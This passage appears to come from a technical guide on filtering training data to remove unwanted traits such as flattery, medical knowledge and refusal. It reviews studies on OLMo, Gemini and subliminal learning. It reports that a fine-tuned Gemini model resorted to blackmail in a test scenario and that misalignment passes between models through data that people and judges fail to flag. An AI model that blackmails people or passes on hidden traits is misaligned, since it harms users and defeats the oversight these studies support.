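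A filter for quality can also change a corpus's topics and style. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages about education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their scores in all 26 subject areas it tested. The original labels may be part of the problem. On the pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, people's scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. Those pages were chosen as extreme cases, so the typical gap could be smaller.

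Later projects use variations of the same basic method. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) scores German pages separately for coherence, information and educational value. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) labels individual lines rather than documents or tokens, and reports better results from training the whole encoder than from fitting a classifier on top of a frozen one. For Turkish, *MoganBERT-TR* (2026) adds a second round of distillation. Its first classifier could process only about 97 documents a second, so the project used that classifier's keep-or-discard decisions to train a simpler one that was about 90 times faster. The two agreed on 94.4% of new documents, though the fast classifier may also have learned the slow one's mistakes.

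### An independent test of token filtering

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) rebuilt the token filter and compared it with a document filter based on frozen text embeddings. To train the document classifier, they had a language model label 50,000 pages as medical or not. At the threshold with the best F1, the filter would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus. They lowered the threshold until the filter removed 20% of all tokens, which raised recall to 99% but lowered precision to 45%.

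They trained models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters, and the table shows results for the largest. The first two columns give the increase in loss on the correct answers to test questions, relative to an unfiltered model. The last column gives the number of tokens of medical papers needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | Tokens to match |
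|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2,090,000 |

Token filtering more than doubled the damage to medicine, but also to biology. This neither confirms nor contradicts Rathi and Radford's finding, which came from comparing models that were equally bad at medicine. A document filter strict enough to match the token filter on medicine might have harmed biology more.

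Suppression is Glarou and Jaggi's own addition. Once every 50 training steps, they take a step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. This adds about 2% to the compute. Suppression also requires a different threshold, because every harmless document in the suppression set makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. For this set they used only the highest-scoring documents, with a precision of 94% and a recall of 51%.

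Attacking any of these defences takes few tokens in absolute terms. Even with suppression, matching the unfiltered model on medical papers took only 0.01% as many tokens as pretraining. But when the token-filtered model with 521 million parameters matched the unfiltered model of the same size on those papers, its loss on medical questions was still 2.34 higher, down only from 2.64.

### Behaviours and larger models

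Medicine is a favourable test because it has a distinctive vocabulary, while deceit and flattery mostly use ordinary words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Rathi and Radford didn't test unwanted character traits, but they suspect that their results would extend to them. Their explanation of the refusal results gives a reason to doubt this, because a model can learn to recognise medical words as unfamiliar, whereas the words in toxic text also appear in harmless text.

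Loss masking could still help the flattery team during fine-tuning. The team could exclude an undeserved compliment from the loss and keep the useful advice that follows it. An SAE feature for praise couldn't supply the labels for this by itself.

The other open question is whether the trend continues in models far larger than 1.8 billion parameters. Bigger models train on more text, so a filter with the same miss rate lets more unwanted material through. If 5% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens were medical and a filter missed a tenth of it, 75 billion medical tokens would remain, about twice the total number of tokens that the largest model in Rathi and Radford's study was trained on. They warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from search results in its prompt.

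O'Brien and colleagues, cited by Rathi and Radford, tested filtering on a larger model and a more dangerous subject. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the model resisted adversarial fine-tuning about ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. The filter didn't protect against attackers who supplied the missing information in the prompt, so a developer would need other safeguards too.

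Compute is unlikely to be the main obstacle at this scale. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a multi-stage filter that used less than 1% of the model's training compute. Getting good labels may be harder. Rathi and Radford used labels from models far more capable than the ones they trained, but a frontier developer has no stronger model to label its data.

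## When removing labelled examples does not change the model

The flattery team may label its 100,000 replies accurately, remove the worst ones, retrain, and find that the model flatters users as much as before. Rosser and Lee, working with Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, got this result for six of the seven behaviours they tried to filter out of OLMo 3. Their filters had worked on a simpler dataset, so poor labels probably don't fully explain the failure.

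### A control with known bad examples

The simpler dataset is the even mix of risky financial advice and harmless conversations. Each method removed 6,000 examples from it, and the retrained models then answered each of eight questions 100 times.

| Method of removal | Bad examples found | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 2,981 | 13.9% |
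| Gradients (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 163 | 0% |
| True source labels | 100% | 0 | 0% |

The activation-shift method compares the model before and after fine-tuning. With *h*₀(*x*) and *h*₁(*x*) as the two models' average activations on example *x*, the score is

*s*(*x*) = *v* · (*h*₁(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*))

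where *v* is the average of the same difference over prompts that elicit the behaviour, scaled to length one. An example scores high if fine-tuning changed the model's activations on it in the same way as on those prompts.

Gradients flagged more of the bad examples than activation shift did, but removing the examples they flagged left twice as much misalignment. The bad examples they missed may have been the more harmful ones, since Paulo and colleagues found that bad examples differ greatly in their effect. The gap could also come from chance differences between training runs.

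This test is easy in one respect, because all the bad examples are about finance and a filter that detected only the topic would have passed. Still, it shows that the filters and the retraining work when a behaviour comes from one narrow source.

### Seven behaviours in OLMo 3

Between pretraining and SFT, OLMo 3 has a mid-training stage of 100 billion tokens, focused on maths, code, instruction following and written-out reasoning. Rosser and Lee took the 7-billion-parameter model from the end of this stage and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the real SFT data with the same mix of categories. They used LoRA with a rank of 64, which limits the change in each weight matrix to the product of two thin matrices, one with 64 columns and the other with 64 rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this trains about 3% as many numbers as training the full matrix would.

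They chose seven behaviours that the model showed more after fine-tuning:

- using bold and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- siding with the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with the four methods from the control, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. A judge scored the new model's answers to 100 questions.

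Refusal was the only behaviour that responded reliably to removing labelled examples. For the other behaviours, removing the top 10% of examples generally did no better than removing a random 10%, and removing 25% didn't help much more. In one longer experiment, removing more and more of the examples that the judge ranked highest for both-sides framing reduced the behaviour, but removing random examples reduced it just as fast.

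A poor ranking can't easily explain two of the results. In the first, the model still used bold text after every bold marker was deleted from the training data, though a count of answers with bold would miss a drop from ten bold phrases per answer to one. In the second, Rosser and Lee trained the model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. The political leanings, both-sides framing and ethical frameworks still appeared. Bold text and validation of feelings rose less than with the full data, and refusal didn't rise at all.

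They then took the quarter of the full dataset that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal and added it to the coding problems, and the model began to refuse. This is good evidence that those examples teach refusal. A comparison run with random examples added would make the evidence stronger, because ordinary conversations might have had some of the same effect.

### Behaviour the model already had

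If fine-tuning mostly brings out habits the model already had, as Rosser and Lee suspect, then any data that trains it to answer as an assistant, even a set of coding problems, should bring out all of them. Mid-training is a plausible source of these habits, since it included Tülu 3's data, and the developers reused some of that data for SFT.

To test this, they started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay, ", a common opening in its own reasoning, and let it continue. Without any fine-tuning, the model moved towards the fine-tuned model on nearly every behaviour and closed the gap completely on some. A sizeable gap remained for bold text, validation of feelings and refusal, and refusal didn't increase at all. Coding problems were also worst at producing these three behaviours.

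In another test, they took answers from the published OLMo 3 model, cut each one off just before the behaviour appeared, and had the mid-trained model finish it. For most behaviours, it continued much as the published model did. The exceptions were refusal and validation of feelings, so SFT seems to teach those two.

Validation of feelings does not fit this explanation well. Fine-tuning appears to teach it, but the model still did it after the removal of 2,500 examples, even though only about 50 contain the typical wording.

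Mid-training can't be the only source either. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model from before mid-training for four times as long, it showed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better on that model, especially for validation of feelings, but some of the filtered models were worse assistants in general.

### Effects spread across the data

Alternatively, fine-tuning may teach the behaviour, but through so many examples that no filter finds enough of them. Suppose the rate of a behaviour is *n*/(*n* + 10), where *n* is the number of examples that encourage it. With 1,000 such examples, the rate is 99%. A filter that removes 90% of them leaves 100, and the rate is still 91%. The filter would have to remove 99% of them, leaving 10, to halve the rate.

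Google DeepMind's interpretability team found something similar in Gemini. An earlier Google DeepMind paper, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, had attributed most of the model's safety-relevant traits to pretraining and SFT rather than reinforcement learning, so SFT data was a natural place to filter. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, the team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of OLMo's SFT prompts. One version used responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and another used OLMo's original responses, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

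With Gemini's responses, the model refused to believe that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. With the original responses, both traits largely disappeared. The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible:

- **Date confusion:** 734 prompts where either response mentioned a date.
- **Blackmail:** 540 prompts where either response involved role-play.

Replacing Gemini's responses to just these prompts with the original ones removed the trait, but dropping the prompts from the dataset had almost no effect.

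A replacement shows the model different behaviour on the same kind of prompt. After a deletion, the model can learn only from the related examples that remain, and the researchers suggest that it still learns the behaviour from milder forms in those examples. Epifano's results with corrected medical advice fit the same pattern.

The Gemini result also makes the coding experiment harder to interpret. All of OLMo's SFT responses come from a few models, so training on coding answers could teach OLMo those models' general habits. The same behaviours would then appear whether the training elicited them or taught them. The "Okay" test is better evidence for elicitation because it involves no training.

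### Limits of the OLMo study

Rosser and Lee's fine-tuned model gave a usable, in-role answer only 49% of the time, compared with 14.5% before fine-tuning and 98% for the published model. Some of the measured increase in each behaviour may therefore have come from the model giving usable answers more often. Filtering had its largest effect when a probe targeted ethical frameworks, but the retrained model also resembled the mid-trained one on every other behaviour, so its fine-tuning had apparently failed.

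The judge was also instructed, unusually, to look for indirect influence and for signs such as deference and hedging, and to ignore whether the example's topic was relevant. That may be a poor way to find examples with bold text or comforting phrases. The control used the same prompt with a different rubric, but the bad advice there was easy to recognise.

With only 100 questions per behaviour, moderate effects could go unnoticed. If half the answers show a behaviour, the sampling error is about 10 percentage points either way. A full SFT run, with 100 times as much data and no LoRA, could also teach behaviours that this short run only elicited.

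### Why filtering preference pairs worked better

Xiao and Aranguri had more success with OLMo 2, where removing preference pairs cut harmful compliance by more than half. One likely reason is that the model almost never complied with the harmful requests before preference training, so it had little existing tendency for other data to bring out. Another is that the fault was a failure to refuse, and refusal is the behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter.

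Preference training also narrows what the model learns from each example. SFT makes everything in a response more likely, including its general assistant style, but a preference pair about compliance does little to reinforce habits that both responses share.

But the largest reduction in the OLMo 2 study came from dropping all the responses of four source models, so some of that effect was probably spread across the data as well. The two studies differ in model, training stage, dataset size and behaviour, and nobody has separated the effects of these factors. The flattery team therefore can't assume that a filter will work just because the team's data consists of pairs.

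### Traits that leave no trace in the content

Subliminal learning is the extreme case of a spread-out effect. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept 10,000 outputs that contained only numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model without the owl prompt had no such effect.

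Misalignment passed from teacher to student through more realistic data. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher model on insecure code, then had it write solutions to school maths problems. They discarded every wrong answer and every solution that a judge found even slightly suspicious, 56% of the total. A student model trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. People, a judge and the model itself with the examples in its prompt all failed to reliably detect the trait in the filtered data.

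Cloud and colleagues prove that such transfer can happen with any training text if the teacher and student start from the same weights. The core of the argument is short for a student that minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be the matrix that records how each output on the training text changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ_T, and a training step of size *η* changes the student's weights by

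Δ_S = *η* *J*ᵀ*J* Δ_T

The overlap between the two changes is

Δ_T · Δ_S = *η* ‖*J*Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher. Suppose a model has two weights, and the teacher's love of owls comes from a change of (2, 0). If the training text has one output that depends equally on both weights, *J* is (1, 1) and the student moves along (2, 2). The owl weight changes even though the text has nothing to do with owls. The proof covers small steps and doesn't say how large the effect will be.

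### How far subliminal learning extends

Later findings differ on how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that transfer was strongest at a middle LoRA rank, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

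In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer without LoRA, in a model with 160 million parameters. They also found transfer between models with different starting weights, which Cloud and colleagues had mostly not seen. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the median increase among those students.

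| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models is therefore possible but usually weak. Google DeepMind had argued against subliminal learning as the cause of Gemini's traits because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash start from different weights. Tang and colleagues' result weakens that argument, although such small effects would hardly explain traits as strong as Gemini's.

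Tang and colleagues also explain part of the transfer. They counted how often the teacher used each number, then replaced the numbers in ordinary sequences with random draws at those frequencies. Training on these sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. When the signal is a slight excess of some numbers across 10,000 sequences, no single sequence is a bad example, so labelling each sequence separately cannot detect it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reviews other experiments, in which most of the signal lay in rare tokens where teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. Ignoring those tokens in training largely stopped the transfer, but finding them requires knowing which traits to compare.

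A student model can pick up a teacher's trait from text the teacher didn't write. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that gives a student a trait by selecting existing preference pairs that agree with a prompted teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trains only on its own outputs, and the trait passes through a judge's scores. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed chains of models, each trained on the previous one's outputs, and found that once a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly.

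A team that suspects such a trait can examine the trained weights instead of the data. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, fine-tune one base model separately on several datasets from the same teacher. They assume that the trait changes the weights by a similar amount each time, while the skills learned vary with the task. With Δ̄ as the average change in weights and *S* as the covariance matrix of the changes, their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

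*S*⁻¹ Δ̄

Suppose four datasets change the weights by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along the trait direction and by 2, 2, 6 and 6 along a skill direction. The averages are 1 and 4, so the average change points mostly along the skill direction. The variances are 0.01 and 4. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 and 1, which points almost entirely along the trait direction.

Amplifying this direction made the model mention the teacher's favourite animal in unrelated answers, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences. The method always returns some direction, so a person still has to find out whether it represents a trait. A simpler precaution for the flattery team is to record which model wrote each reply and avoid using replies from a flattering model, particularly one that shares a base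 model with the student.

### A retraining test

The team can test whether its labels identify the replies that matter by training several models on different versions of the data. The flattery rates below are invented.

| Training data | Flattery rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8% |
| All 100,000 replies | 30% |
| Random 10,000 removed | 29% |
| Top 10,000 removed | 27% |
| Top 10,000 rewritten without flattery | 14% |
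| Coding replies only | 9% |
| Coding replies plus a random 10,000 | 12% |
| Coding replies plus the top 10,000 | 24% |

The labels identify replies that teach flattery, since adding the top-ranked replies to the coding data doubles the flattery rate compared with adding random replies. Removing them lowers flattery by only two points more than removing random ones, evidently because the other 90,000 replies teach it too. Rewriting the replies is therefore a better remedy here than removing some of them. If the coding replies alone had produced a rate of 28%, the model would probably have learned flattery before this stage, and the team would do better to look at earlier data or change the training objective.

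The random replies should match the flagged ones in length and source model. Otherwise, removing the flagged replies might remove more text than removing the random ones, or remove most of one source model's output.

Each version needs several training runs with different seeds, and each run of a random version needs a new random selection. If the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of *σ*, the difference between two averages of *k* runs has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*k*). With a *σ* of 3 points, the standard error is 4.2 points for one run per version, 1.9 for five and 1.2 for twelve. A difference has to be at least twice the standard error to be convincing, so even twelve runs couldn't confirm the two-point difference in the table. Five runs would be more than enough to confirm the gap between 24% and 12%.

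Seven versions with five runs each require 35 training runs, and retraining was already the most resource-intensive part of Rosser and Lee's study. The team could first use LoRA on a sample of the data, then repeat the decisive comparison with its real training method. It should also test each model with the system prompts it will use in deployment, because a trait can seem to vanish when the prompt differs from the one used in training.

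Every run should test for behaviours other than flattery. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that student models often pick up traits related to the teacher's trait as well as the trait itself, so the team should check for related behaviours such as giving in to a user who is wrong. The team should also measure how often the model gives a usable answer, since a model that has stopped answering properly will flatter less too.
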